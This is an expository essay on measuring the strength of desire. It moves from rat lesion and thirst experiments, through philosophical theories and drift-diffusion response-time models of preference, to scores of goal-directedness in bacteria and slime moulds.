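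One possible explanation is that the amount a rat eats from an open dish, though the most obvious measure of hunger, is a poor one. That amount depends on when the rat stops as well as on how keen it was to start, so a rat whose brain doesn't register that it has had enough can eat a great deal without ever being very hungry. People do the same when they keep eating peanuts in front of the television but wouldn't go out to get more. Miller and his colleagues leaned towards this explanation, and described the damage as decreasing "hunger" while increasing the amount eaten.

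### Three measures of thirst

Miller then compared ways of measuring thirst. An experimenter can record how much water a rat drinks. She can also record how fast it presses a lever that delivers water only occasionally, so that the rat doesn't fill up. Or she can add increasing amounts of bitter quinine to the water and note when the rat stops drinking.

Psychologists of the time treated thirst as an "intervening variable". As *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* explains, one set of operations, such as hours without water, establishes the drive, and another set measures the resulting behaviour. Miller asked when we need this extra variable. Suppose we make rats thirsty in three ways, by withholding water, feeding them dry food or injecting them with salt solution, and use the three measures above. Without thirst as a variable, we need nine laws, one for each pairing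 of a treatment with a measure. With it, we need six, three for how much thirst each treatment produces and three for how each behaviour depends on thirst. With two treatments and two measures, we would need four laws either way.

This simplification works only if the measures move together. Suppose that twelve hours without water and a certain dose of salt each lead a rat to drink 8 millilitres. If drinking depends on a single amount of thirst, the two treatments have probably produced the same amount, and they should also produce the same rate of lever pressing and the same tolerance of quinine. If the deprived rat presses 60 times an hour and the rat given salt presses 30, drinking and pressing probably don't both depend on a single amount of thirst. If we plot presses against millilitres for every treatment, the points should all lie on one rising curve. The curve may flatten out because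 a rat's stomach holds only so much, so two very thirsty rats may drink the same amount but tolerate different amounts of quinine. But no treatment should produce more drinking and less pressing than another.

The measures didn't always agree in this way, and Miller advised experimenters to use several of them. Measures of rats' preference for sugar also disagreed. Beck and colleagues had found that rats choosing between two drinks preferred sugar water to plain water at concentrations as low as 1.2%. But in *Sucrose reinforcement thresholds for hungry, thirsty, and non-deprived rats*, thirsty rats pressed a lever no more for sugar water than for plain water. Hungry rats pressed more for sugar, averaging 27.9 presses for a 54% solution and 7.8 for water early in a session. One suggested explanation was that two bottles side by side let a rat compare the tastes more directly, or even rinse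 its mouth, which it can't do at a lever.

In other cases, the measures agreed. Miller and others found that a weak electric current in the lateral hypothalamus, another part of the same brain region, could make a full rat eat. The current also made the rat press a lever that had brought it food before, and could even motivate it to learn to press one. If the current had only set off chewing and swallowing, the rat wouldn't have gone to the lever.

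### Hinde's objection to unitary drives

In *Unitary Drives* (1959), the British ethologist Robert Hinde argued against explaining a group of activities by a single drive. Measures of what is supposedly one drive often correlate poorly. Hinde thought that a name like "the thirst drive" leads people to assume that drinking, working for water and tolerating bitterness have a common cause, when they may only often occur together. The name can also make the behaviour seem explained before anyone has looked for the mechanisms.

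Psychologists who studied taste had similar doubts. Paul Thomas Young, whose 1957 review is revisited in the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior's *Ingestive Classics* series, held that no single "appetite" factor ever controls what an animal eats. Young looked for pairs of drinks that rats liked equally, such as a weak sugar solution and a strong one made bitter with quinine. These pairs give an exchange rate between sweetness and bitterness, and Young was interested in how different kinds of hunger and dietary deficiency changed these preferences.

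Poor correlations are weaker evidence for Hinde's conclusion than they seem, because any single test of a rat is noisy. Suppose that drinking and lever pressing both depended only on thirst, but that each test was so unreliable that repeating it gave a correlation of only 0.6 with the first result. Then the correlation between drinking and pressing would also be only 0.6. Noise can't so easily explain why the brain-damaged rats ate more and worked less, because those results are averages, and averaging over enough animals removes most of the noise.

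Hinde's warning about names is harder to answer. Even if six laws could replace nine, this would show only that thirst is a convenient summary. The brain might still contain several separate processes that usually rise and fall together, and brain damage could affect one without the others.

### Causal powers and rewards

Many philosophers think that a desire's strength is its power to move us. Alfred Mele takes a motivational state's strength to be the degree to which it contributes to causing an attempt to do what would satisfy it. Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, explains why we can't infer this strength directly from behaviour. A strong desire may lose to a stronger one and never lead to action. And if lightning left a man permanently unable to attempt anything, some of his desires would still have been stronger than others when it struck.

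On this view, lever presses are evidence of strength, but a desire can be strong without producing any. That helps with the Columbia rats, since a rat on its sixth day without water could strongly desire water but be too weak to walk to it. It helps less with Miller's damaged rats, whose hunger was better than a normal rat's at producing attempts to eat from an open dish but worse at producing attempts to press a lever. To say which hunger had more causal power overall, we would need a way to weigh these attempts against each other, and the idea of a causal power doesn't provide one.

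Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, argues that desires don't always motivate in proportion to their strength. Depression, for example, often leaves desires in place but suppresses their power to motivate. This claim defends the theory that our lives go well to the extent that our desires are fulfilled against the objection that severely depressed people seem to want nothing, and so can't have frustrated desires. In self-sacrifice, a weaker desire may motivate someone more than its strength would suggest, as when a father kills himself so that the life insurance will pay for his children's education.

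This is a plausible description of many cases of depression, but it makes the strength of a desire harder to measure. If someone can strongly desire something, be able to act on it, and still not act, then we can't use lever pressing or its human equivalents to determine how strong a desire is, and we need some other sign.

Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly explain the strength of a desire in terms of learning. On their account, wanting something for its own sake means that the brain treats it as a reward, and wanting it more strongly means that the brain treats it as a bigger reward. Something is a reward in this sense if its representation contributes to the signals that drive a certain kind of unconscious learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder locates these signals in the brain system that releases dopamine, and thinks that desire normally causes action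 and pleasure but could exist without them. Some of the evidence comes from rats, which still seem to enjoy tastes after experimenters have destroyed this system.

Warden, however, had already rejected learning as a measure of drive, because starvation can make a rat too agitated to run a maze well. A rat that learns slowly might therefore still want the food badly.

A perfect record of learning would not determine the scale either. In the simplest models, the rat expects a certain reward from a pellet, and each pellet moves that expectation some fraction of the way toward the actual reward. If the fraction is a fifth and the reward is 10, an expectation of 0 rises to 2 after one pellet and 3.6 after two. For a second rat whose reward is 10,000, it rises to 2,000 and then 3,600. If the second rat's choice sharpness is a thousand times lower, the two rats will learn and choose in exactly the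 same way.

Recording dopamine cells directly would not avoid this problem, though it would supply a unit, such as spikes per second. If one rat's cells fire twice as fast as another's for the same pellet, the first rat may want the pellet twice as much, or its brain may use more spikes to signal the same degree of wanting. To rule out the second possibility, we would already need some way to compare the two rats' desires.

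Burdman objects for a different reason, arguing that the reward theory captures only one thing we mean by a strong desire but is presented as a full account. The theory also seems to imply that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire, which is hard to accept just to get a simple definition.

### Two numbers for one desire

In *Breaking the Law of Desire* (2005), Joshua Gert suggests that many desires need two numbers to describe their capacity to motivate, and that neither number is the desire's strength. The "law" is that someone with two incompatible desires will act on the stronger one, other things being equal. If Gert is right, it may often be wrong to say that one of two conflicting desires is stronger than, weaker than or exactly as strong as the other, and not because strength is vague or hard to find out.

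Miller's rats can illustrate how this might work, though Gert's own two numbers concern desires that conflict within one agent. Suppose we score each rat's hunger by how much it eats when food is freely available and by how much unpleasantness it will accept to get food, and that the damaged rat scores 9 and 3 and the normal rat 6 and 5. Neither hunger is stronger on both scores, but they aren't equally strong either. If they were, raising the normal rat's second score slightly, to 5.5, would make its hunger the stronger of the two. But the damaged rat would still score higher on eating, so we still couldn't say which hunger is stronger.

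The suggestion fits the lesion experiments surprisingly well. Lever pressing, lid lifting and tolerance of quinine all changed in the same direction, so a single number for accepted unpleasantness could cover all three. The suggestion would fail if someone found rats with lesions that worked less than normal rats but tolerated more quinine, because two numbers would no longer be enough.

### Craving

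Burdman argues that "strong" picks out several properties of a desire, none of which is its real strength. A desire may feel intense, have a large effect on learning, or be powerful in producing action. These candidates are familiar, and Burdman adds two that concern time. Persistence is how long a person stays disposed to want something and how well this disposition survives hardship and contrary reasons. Professional athletes, for example, keep wanting to win through years of strict diets and pressure. Recurrence is how often the desire comes to mind. Burdman imagines Renata, a teenage guitarist who thinks about buying an electric guitar several times a day and has trouble putting the thought away.

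The main test case is addiction. When researchers ask people with addictions to rate their cravings, average ratings rarely reach the top of the scale, although most people would call a drug craving a very strong desire. Burdman also argues that people with addictions can usually resist any one urge. Their desires are so hard to live with because the urges keep coming back for years, despite the trouble they cause. Some craving questionnaires therefore measure frequency as well as intensity.

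How often a craving occurs can matter more than how hard it is to resist. Suppose one man has 20 mild cravings a day and resists each of them 98% of the time, independently of the others. His chance of resisting them all is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%, for a day and about 6% for a week. Another man has one strong craving a day, which he resists only 80% of the time. He has a 21% chance of getting through the week. If we measured only how hard each craving was to resist, we would conclude that the second man had the worse problem.

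Felt intensity also has weaknesses as a measure of desire. Burdman cites a finding that smokers report stronger cravings when they believe they will soon be able to smoke. It would be odd to say that a smoker wants a cigarette less just because she is on a long flight, and more as the plane lands. Her expectations have probably changed how the desire feels without changing how strong it is.

I think the same kind of doubt applies to recurrence.

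How often Renata thinks about guitars depends partly on how many music shops she walks past. If she spent the summer on a farm, she might think about the guitar only once a week and still want it just as much. To compare how strongly two people want something by how often they think about it, we would have to expose them to the same reminders, much as the Columbia group gave every rat the same current.

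Burdman's examples show that these properties are different and that any one of them can lead people to call a desire strong, but not that the properties have separate causes. Burdman allows that there may be causal links between them. A single underlying quantity could still make a desire intense, lasting and frequent, even if other influences sometimes hide the connection.

### One hunger with several costs

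A single quantity of hunger can explain the behavior of Miller's rats if brain damage also made pressing the lever more burdensome. For example, a mouthful might be worth 12 to a damaged rat and 10 to a normal one, while the effort of pressing the lever for it subtracts 8 for the damaged rat and 4 for the normal one. The damaged rat wants food more and eats more from the open dish. At the lever, it gains only 4 from each mouthful while the normal rat gains 6, so the damaged rat presses less.

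This is believable for levers and heavy lids, since an obese rat may find any exertion harder. But being fat doesn't obviously make quinine taste worse, so the damage would have to change the cost of bitterness too. And if we can adjust every cost separately, the explanation could fit almost any result. We would have six averages to explain (two kinds of rat on three measures) and eight numbers to choose (one food value and three costs for each kind of rat).

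To test the explanation, we would have to measure the costs in some other way. For example, we could make both kinds of rat thirsty, have them press the lever for water, and see how much quinine they accept in it. If the damaged rats worked as hard for water as normal rats and accepted as much quinine, higher costs couldn't explain why they gave up on food.

Experiments on body weight give some support to the idea of a single hunger. In 1961 Falk reported that damaged rats kept at 75% to 80% of normal weight responded for food at an increased rate. In 1972 Marks and Remley found that damaged rats responded no less than normal rats once they were down to 90% of the normal rats' weight, but still responded less at 90% of their own obese weight. So the damage alone doesn't make rats unwilling to work, and much of the conflict between eating and working may come from comparing fat rats with thin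 ones. We still don't know why fat rats work less. Lever pressing may tire them more, or their stores of fat may make them want food less.

The measures can also disagree because of what a rat believes. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then tested them when they were no longer hungry. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets on a full stomach. Apparently they had to learn that the pellets were less good when they weren't hungry. Pressing depends on how good a rat expects the food to be, but a rat that is eating can taste it, so the two measures could disagree even if hunger were a single quantity and neither pressing nor eating took any effort.

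So the disagreements refute the claim that hunger is one quantity which any convenient measure will track, but hunger could still be one quantity among several influences on behaviour. This view would be more credible if researchers could measure how strongly effort and unpleasantness deter a rat working for water, add a single number for its hunger, and correctly predict how much it would eat, how much it would press a lever for food, and how much unpleasantness it would tolerate to get it.

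## People whose choices take longer when options are close

The time someone takes to choose may also be evidence of how strongly they want something, and it can be measured without levers, shocks or bitter water. Suppose two diners both order the fish, one at once and the other after a minute of wavering between it and the lamb. We would naturally infer that the quick diner has the stronger preference for fish over lamb. The psychologist Dashiell reported in 1937 that people took longer to choose between colours when they liked them about equally. People also take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together.

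Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, asked whether we can infer a person's preferences from their response times. People chose between gambles and sure sums, between $25 now and more money later, and between ways of dividing money with a stranger. For each task, the researchers used each person's choices to estimate a number that summarised their preferences. For gambles, the number was loss aversion. Someone with a loss aversion of 2 needs a possible gain of $20 to accept an equal chance of losing $10.

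In one version of the gambling task, 61 people first decided whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Accepting and refusing are equally good for someone whose loss aversion is 12/7.5, or 1.6, which is called the question's indifference point. The 44 people who refused presumably had a loss aversion above 1.6, but their refusals don't show how far above. Their response times on this single question gave a rough indication. People who refused faster tended to be more loss averse, judging by all 30 of their choices, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

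Konovalov and Krajbich did two similar tests with other data. In one, they took a few questions that most people answered the same way and checked whether response times still ranked those people correctly. In the other, they ignored the choices and averaged the indifference points of the slowest tenth of each person's answers. The last two columns show how well each method matched the preferences estimated from choices.

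| Task | People | Questions each | Time limit | Correlation, same answers | Correlation, slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 39 | 276 | None | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Money now or later | 41 | 216 | 3 seconds | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Dividing money, stranger gets more | 30 | 48 | 10 seconds | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Dividing money, stranger gets less | 30 | 72 | 10 seconds | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Slow choices were also less stable. When people saw the same gamble twice, the choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the choices they repeated.

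Response times carry information about preferences that a single choice doesn't. But loss aversion is an exchange rate, the amount of possible gain a person demands for each dollar at risk. The experiments show that people slow down when an offer is close to their own rate, not that people who answer quickly want something more strongly in absolute terms.

### When the more frequent choice is misleading

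Response times can also correct a mistake we might make by looking at choices alone. Suppose a man picks tea on 60 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other 40. He prefers tea by 1 unit on the tea mornings and coffee by 3 units on the coffee mornings. His average preference for tea is (60 × 1 − 40 × 3)/100 = −0.6, so on average he prefers coffee, although he usually picks tea. The noisy-choice rule excludes such cases by assuming symmetric variation.

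Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, proved that response times can sometimes reveal the average preference without this assumption. They still assume that a larger difference in utility on a given morning produces a faster choice, and that this relationship is the same for tea and coffee. If, whatever deadline we pick, the man has chosen tea before it at least as often as coffee, then his average utility for tea is at least as high as for coffee.

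This is because, with a deadline of one second for example, the teas he chose in time come from mornings when tea led by more than a certain amount, and the coffees from mornings when coffee led by more than the same amount. We don't need to know that amount. If tea is ahead at every deadline, then leads above any given size favour tea at least as often as coffee, so the average lead can't favour coffee. The man in the example fails this condition because his coffee choices are fast, so we would not wrongly conclude that he prefers tea.

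Lopsided preferences of this kind can arise naturally. In a working paper with the same title, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) describe someone whose attitude to risk varies from day to day. She chooses a one-in-twenty chance of 20 over a guaranteed 1 only 40% of the time, even though the gamble's utility to her is slightly higher on average.

If the variation is symmetric, response times can also predict choices nobody has observed. If a woman picks both crisps and nuts over raisins, but picks crisps faster, she probably prefers crisps to nuts. The exact rule compares particular percentiles of her response times, adjusted for how often she makes each choice. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports a test with 31 people and 17 snacks, using only choices between each snack and one reference snack. The method correctly predicted about 80% of choices between the other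 snacks, compared with 74% for a standard model without response times. For pairs where the choices alone implied no ranking, predictions from response times were right about 65% of the time.

### Evidence that drifts to a boundary

The theorem gives the order of two options. To get a number for strength, researchers usually use the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. It treats a choice between A and B as a running total of evidence. The total starts at 0 and moves by d per second on average, with random jitter of size s. The person chooses A when the total reaches +a and B when it reaches −a.

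Here d is the drift, and it is larger when she prefers A by more. The boundary a is her caution, meaning how much evidence she requires before she commits. A larger drift makes her choices both faster and more reliable, while a larger boundary makes them slower and more reliable. If the drift isn't zero, the model has two simple formulas:

log-odds of choosing A = 2da/s²

mean decision time = (a/d) · tanh(da/s²)

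The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. In this model it equals the share of choices for A minus the share for B.

Suppose Dina and Emil each choose tea over coffee 80% of the time, but Dina takes 1 second on average and Emil takes 2. Both choose tea at odds of four to one, so for each of them 2da/s² = ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and da/s² ≈ 0.693. The tanh of 0.693 is 0.6, which equals the 80% chance of choosing tea minus the 20% chance of choosing coffee.

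Dina's mean time of 1 second therefore equals 0.6 × a/d, so a/d ≈ 1.67. Multiplying this by 0.693 gives (a/s)² ≈ 1.155. For Emil, both a/d and (a/s)² are twice as large.

| | Dina | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses tea | 80% | 80% |
| Mean decision time | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Strength relative to noise, d/s | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Caution relative to noise, a/s | 1.07 | 1.52 |

Dina has a stronger preference for tea than Emil, relative to noise, but he chooses it just as reliably because he is more cautious. If he kept his caution but had Dina's drift, he would choose tea about 88% of the time and take about 1.8 seconds. We couldn't separate strength from caution using their choices alone, because the log-odds depend only on the product of the two, da.

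Older adults explore less randomly than younger ones when they choose between two options with uncertain payoffs. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* used response times to trace this age difference to the boundary. From choices alone, we might think that older adults see a bigger difference between the options.

Timing also helps when someone always makes the same choice, because the noisy-choice rule then has no best estimate. If a/s is 1.5 and d/s is 3, the person will choose B only about once in 8,000 trials. Doubling the drift makes B rarer still and cuts the mean decision time from half a second to a quarter of a second. No ordinary experiment would detect the change from choices alone.

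The same reasoning applies to a crowd. If 80% of people choose one answer over another, everyone may mildly prefer it, or 80% may strongly prefer it while 20% strongly prefer the other. The second crowd has a much stronger average preference and will answer faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), which concerns people who compare AI outputs, proves that choices and response times together can identify the average preference of an anonymous crowd, provided everyone has the same boundary.

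### Doubling the drift, the boundary and the noise

If we double d, a and s together, the choice probabilities and the full distribution of response times stay the same. The log-odds become 2(2d)(2a)/(2s)², which equals 2da/s², and the ratio a/d doesn't change. The data determine only the ratios d/s and a/s, so researchers must set one of the three parameters by convention. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) sets the noise s to 1, which gives Dina a drift of 0.65. With the noise set to 10, her drift would be 6.5.

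If we count each tea as +1 and each coffee as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is d/a, regardless of the noise. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) bases its method on this ratio. Dina's ratio is 0.6 and Emil's is 0.3. But the ratio measures strength relative to caution, so Emil would also score lower than Dina if his preference were as strong as hers and he were more careful.

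We also need a link between drift and utility. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training AI systems from human comparisons, describes the usual assumption that drift is proportional to the difference in utility:

d = k · [U(tea) − U(coffee)]

Each unit of utility produces k units of drift, and choice sharpness β is 2ka/s². With response times, we can estimate a/s separately, but we can estimate k/s only as a product with the utility gap. Multiplying all of Dina's utilities by a thousand would therefore still be undetectable, because dividing k/s by a thousand would cancel the change.

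This matters less within one person. If Dina's d/s is 0.65 for tea over coffee and 1.3 for tea over water, the second utility gap is twice the first, as long as k/s stays the same. This holds even if her caution differs between the two sets of choices, which we couldn't allow for with choice frequencies alone. But to say that Dina prefers tea by more than Emil does, we have to assume that k/s is the same for both of them, because Emil may have just as large a utility gap and a noisier brain.

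We can't use the theorem about deadlines to detect a change in the scale of utility either. Benkert and colleagues show in general that response times can establish a fact about preferences if it stays true under every change of scale consistent with what we know about the link between utility and response time. When we know very little about that link, response times can still establish the order of two options, but not the size of the gap between them.

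### Slow hands and falling boundaries

The formulas for Dina and Emil treat the whole response time as decision time, but people also have to read the options and press a button. Suppose Emil spends one of his two seconds on this, and Dina spends almost none. Emil's decision time is then 1 second, about the same as Dina's, so the two have about the same strength and caution. If we ignored the delay, we would underestimate his strength by 29% and overestimate his caution by 41%. With many trials, researchers can estimate a constant delay, because it shifts all the response times equally without spreading them out. A delay that varies from trial to trial is harder to separate from decision time.

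The boundary may also change during a decision. If a person has gone a long time without deciding, the options are probably about equally good, so it makes sense to settle for less evidence. *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice* used a model in which the boundary is flat for a while and then falls. The two formulas don't hold when the boundary falls, so strengths calculated from them can be wrong. But the theorem about deadlines still recovers the right order of preference from data generated by a drift-diffusion model with falling boundaries.

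In the simplest version of the model, which has a constant boundary, a constant drift and an unbiased start, people should take equally long over their usual and unusual choices. But Konovalov and Krajbich found that choices against a person's estimated preferences were slower, even after accounting for how close the options were. A falling boundary could explain this, but so could a drift that varies between trials or a starting point nearer to one option.

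More realistic models have more unknowns. The food-choice model has eight free parameters. Konovalov and Krajbich fitted a simpler model to each person's response times alone, but in the task about money now or later they had to drop 16 of 39 people because the estimates reached the edge of the permitted range. They could keep these people by assuming that everyone had the same boundary, but differences in caution could then be mistaken for differences in preference. Differences in caution can be large. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, people who took longer over questions with right answers were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57.

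Uncertainty is another difficulty. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, note that people choose more slowly and less predictably when they are unsure how much they value the options. In the simple model, slow and unpredictable choices are signs of a small drift. A diner who has never tried either dish might therefore seem to have a weak preference when she doesn't yet know which she will like.

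Even a perfectly measured drift reflects costs as well as wanting, as the dogs' pushing at the gate did. *Selective enhancement of cost sensitivity by methylphenidate in adult ADHD* models the drift towards accepting an offer as a weighted sum of its benefit and cost, with a negative weight on cost. Varying the benefits and costs separately lets researchers estimate both weights relative to noise. If both weights doubled, we couldn't tell whether the person cared twice as much about everything or had half as much noise. But the drug changed only the weight on costs, and a change in noise would have changed both. *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* links apathy to the weight people give to effort, so an apathetic person's reluctance to act needn't mean that she cares less about the rewards.

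### Comparing groups of people

In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) extended the theorem to compare the preferences of whole groups. For each deadline, they subtract the share of a group that has chosen B from the share that has chosen A. If this difference is at least as large in one group as in another at every deadline, they conclude that the first group prefers A by at least as much on average.

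The first test of the method used questions with known answers, in a survey of 1,102 people in Britain. Participants saw pairs of lines and picked the longer one. In five of the pairs, the lines differed in length by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. The method identified the longer line in all of these pairs except the 2% one, where people were guessing. It also identified which of two pairs had the clearer difference in seven of the ten possible comparisons. It couldn't separate the 4% pair from the 6% pair, although 67% of answers were correct for the first and 74% for the second. The method is therefore more conservative than a simple count of correct answers, which would have separated them.

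The survey also asked people whether they would keep £4 or split it with an organisation. For 13 of 20 organisations, the method showed a stronger preference for donating among people who had rated the organisation highly than among those who had rated it lower. For the other seven, it found no significant difference.

In a second survey, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani asked 1,202 people about political issues such as gender quotas and redistribution. On almost 40% of the questions, the method contradicted a difference between groups that had seemed significant from the answers alone. The researchers suspect that some people gave the answer they thought was socially acceptable. That is plausible, but the survey had no independent measure of what these people really preferred.

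All of these comparisons assume that units of utility are comparable between people, and that a given difference in utility produces the same response time in both groups. The second assumption is doubtful for the questions that compare younger people with older ones. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani didn't correct for age, to keep the test simple, but they recommend that other researchers do. One possible correction divides each person's response time by the time they take to answer a factual question, such as their age. This can correct for slow reading or slow hands, but it can't show whether two groups with the same corrected times also have the same difference in utility, because a factual question doesn't measure how quickly a given difference in utility leads to a choice.

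## Cells and slime moulds that keep going after a disturbance

Biologists can film bacteria and slime moulds moving towards things, even though these organisms have no brain and can't press levers or answer surveys. In the 1970s the philosopher Ernest Nagel identified two features of such movement as marks of a goal, persistence and plasticity, and the biologist Daniel McShea later built on them. A system is persistent if it returns to its course towards a goal after something pushes it off, and plastic if it can find a course to the goal from many different starting points. For example, a homing torpedo is persistent if it turns back towards its target ship after a noisy pod of whales has drawn it away. It is plastic if it finds the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or the west. Persistence in this sense happens over seconds or hours, whereas an athlete may go on wanting to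 win for years.

Most philosophers who wrote about these features asked whether a system has a goal. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, instead asked how goal-directed a system is and proposed one score for each feature.

### Counting moves towards a goal

The persistence score is the share of a system's moves that bring it closer to the goal, corrected for chance. If G of its N moves bring it closer, and a system moving at random would get closer on a fraction R of its moves, then

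P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

On an open line R is 0.5, so a random walker scores 0 on average and a system that never steps back scores 1. Walls change R. A bacterium at the edge of a dish with food in the middle will tend to move inwards even if it ignores the food, because it can't go further out. R is therefore higher there, and the same moves earn a lower score. Researchers can measure a system's persistence without disturbing it, because a disturbance just leaves it in a new place. Lee and McShea therefore treat the tendency to return as the tendency to move towards the goal from wherever the system is.

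To measure plasticity, they plot the length of the system's path to the goal against its starting distance and fit a line with slope S. The score is Q = 1/S. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds four centimetres to the path, plasticity is 0.25.

Lee and McShea first applied the scores to films of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical attractant rose steadily towards one end. *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction, and its runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position every half second and counted its moves in eleven bands along the channel. In one typical band, 14,510 of 27,803 moves (52.2%) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.044.

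The other system was a person who used one fingertip to search for a heat source hidden under a metal plate, moving along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid. He did this 40 times, with the source in different places.

| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | About 0.04 in most bands | 0.39 to 0.48 within four grid units of the heat, 0.09 to 0.26 from there to twelve units |
| Plasticity | 0.71 to one finishing line, 0.50 to another further up the gradient | 0.18 |

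On average, the person began to feel the warmth about four units from the source. He presumably wanted to find it just as much when he was ten units away, but he didn't know which way to go. So a low persistence score may reflect a lack of information rather than a weak goal. Similarly, dung beetles normally walk away from a dung pile in a straight line, guided by polarised light in the sky, but they get lost if an experimenter fits them with a shield that blocks their view of it.

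If we treat each half-second move as a noisy choice between up and down, a 52% rate of going up means that β times the utility gap is about 0.08. As with the dog's choices between meat and biscuit, we can't tell from this number whether the attraction is strong and the steering erratic, or the attraction is weak and the steering better.

### One component or two

Lee and McShea concluded from these results that goal-directedness comes in degrees, because persistence varied with the person's distance from the heat and plasticity varied with the position of the bacteria's finishing line. They also concluded that it has at least two partly independent components, because the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, while the person scored high on persistence and low on plasticity. They add that the two set-ups were too different to say whether a bacterium is more goal-directed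 than a person.

They also explain the independence with a thought experiment about two people. One nearly always moves towards the goal, but in fine zigzags. If each step is a metre long and almost sideways, so that nine steps in ten bring her 10 centimetres closer and the tenth takes her 10 centimetres back, her persistence is 0.8. She walks 12.5 metres for every metre of progress, so her plasticity is only 0.08. The other person mostly dithers and occasionally rushes at the goal. If 98 of every 100 moves are one-centimetre steps, half of them the wrong way, and the other two are ten-metre dashes straight towards the goal, persistence is 0.02 and plasticity is 0.95.

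Persistence and plasticity scores differ here because some steps achieve much more than others, or because most of the movement is sideways. If a system moves along a line in equal steps, with the same chance of a good step everywhere, the two scores are equal. If its persistence is P, each step brings it closer by P step lengths on average. It therefore needs D/P steps to cover a distance of D step lengths, so the slope is 1/P and plasticity is P.

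By this reasoning, bacteria with a persistence of 0.04 should swim about 25 units for each unit of progress, and their plasticity should be near 0.04. Lee and McShea found 0.71 and 0.50. Uneven steps may explain part of the difference, but a bigger reason is probably that they could measure path lengths only for the small share of bacteria that reached the finishing line during filming. They saw no reason why this would bias the slope. But bacteria that wandered would often have run out of time, so the sample probably contains too many that swam straight. The zigzagging walker shows that persistence and plasticity can differ, but these bacteria are weak evidence that they do.

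### A bead on a spring

Another natural measure of persistence is how fast a system returns after a push. Imagine a bead in thick syrup, with a spring pulling it towards a point. The spring pulls with a force of k times the bead's distance x from the point, where k is the spring's stiffness. The syrup resists with a force of γ times the bead's speed, where γ is the drag. In thick syrup the bead's momentum hardly matters, so the two forces balance at every moment:

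γ · dx/dt = −k · x

If we push the bead a distance x₀ from the point and let go, then after a time t it is at

x(t) = x₀ · e^(−(k/γ)t)

The bead returns at a rate of k/γ, where k is the spring's stiffness and γ is the drag. With a stiffness of 2 newtons per metre and a drag of 4 newtons for each metre per second of speed, the rate is 0.5 per second, and the bead's distance from its resting point halves every 1.4 seconds. A spring ten times as stiff in syrup with ten times the drag gives the same motion. We therefore can't tell from a film of the bead whether a quick return is due to a strong pull or weak resistance.

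Random jostling by the syrup's molecules doesn't settle the question either, unless we know how energetic it is. The bead stays in a narrower region if the spring is stiffer or the jostling is weaker. If we multiply the stiffness, the drag and the energy of the jostling by ten, the bead wanders and returns in the same way as before. Similarly, choices and response times stay the same when we double the drift, the boundary and the noise together.

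We can work out the stiffness if we measure the drag separately, by detaching the spring and pulling the bead through the syrup with a known force. If 0.4 newtons moves it at 0.1 metres per second, the drag is 4, so a return rate of 0.5 implies a stiffness of 2. Or we can measure the heat that the bead gives off on its way back, which is ½kx₀². From 10 centimetres away, the bead on the weaker spring gives off 0.01 joules and the bead on the stiffer one gives off 0.1.

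That is all there is to know about how strong the pull is for the bead, but there is more to know for an organism. Suppose we keep moving two cells away from their food, and one will use up to 10 units of energy to get back while the other will use up to 5. This gives us an exchange rate in energy, which is better than one in steps or tunnel crossings because a joule is the same amount of energy for every organism. But using a joule may harm a starving cell much more than a well-fed one.

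The limit also fixes only the ratio of the food's value to the value of a unit of energy, just as Ada's climb did with tea and steps. We can measure the energy the cell spends in standard units, but we have no standard unit for how much the food is worth to it.

Time and energy can also reflect how well an organism moves. *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (2025) describes slime moulds that could escape only by crossing harsh light. They pump fluid around their bodies by contracting, and over a long time they settled on the contraction pattern that transports fluid most efficiently. Their escape coincided with this change. A mould that takes longer to escape may therefore want to leave just as much as a faster one, but be slower to find an efficient way of pumping.

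### A slime mould that avoids light

The slime mould in that study, *Physarum polycephalum*, is a single cell with millions of nuclei. According to Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, it can grow to 900 square centimetres and crawl at up to 5 centimetres an hour. Every part of it contracts and relaxes rhythmically. Food speeds up the contractions nearby and makes that part of the cell more fluid, so the cell's contents flow towards the food. Light has the opposite effect. *Slime moulds use heuristics based on within-patch experience to decide when to leave* cites evidence that light also damages the mould's nuclei and slows its growth.

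Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Food quality and the risk of light exposure affect patch‐choice decisions*, measured how much richer food had to be to outweigh this aversion to light. They first offered moulds a richer and a poorer patch of food, both in the shade. Every mould chose the richer patch, whether or not it was starved and however small the difference in quality. When the richer patch was then moved into the light, the moulds chose the poorer patch if the difference was small and the richer one if it was large. According to Reid, they accepted the light when the richer patch had at least five times the food concentration of the poorer one.

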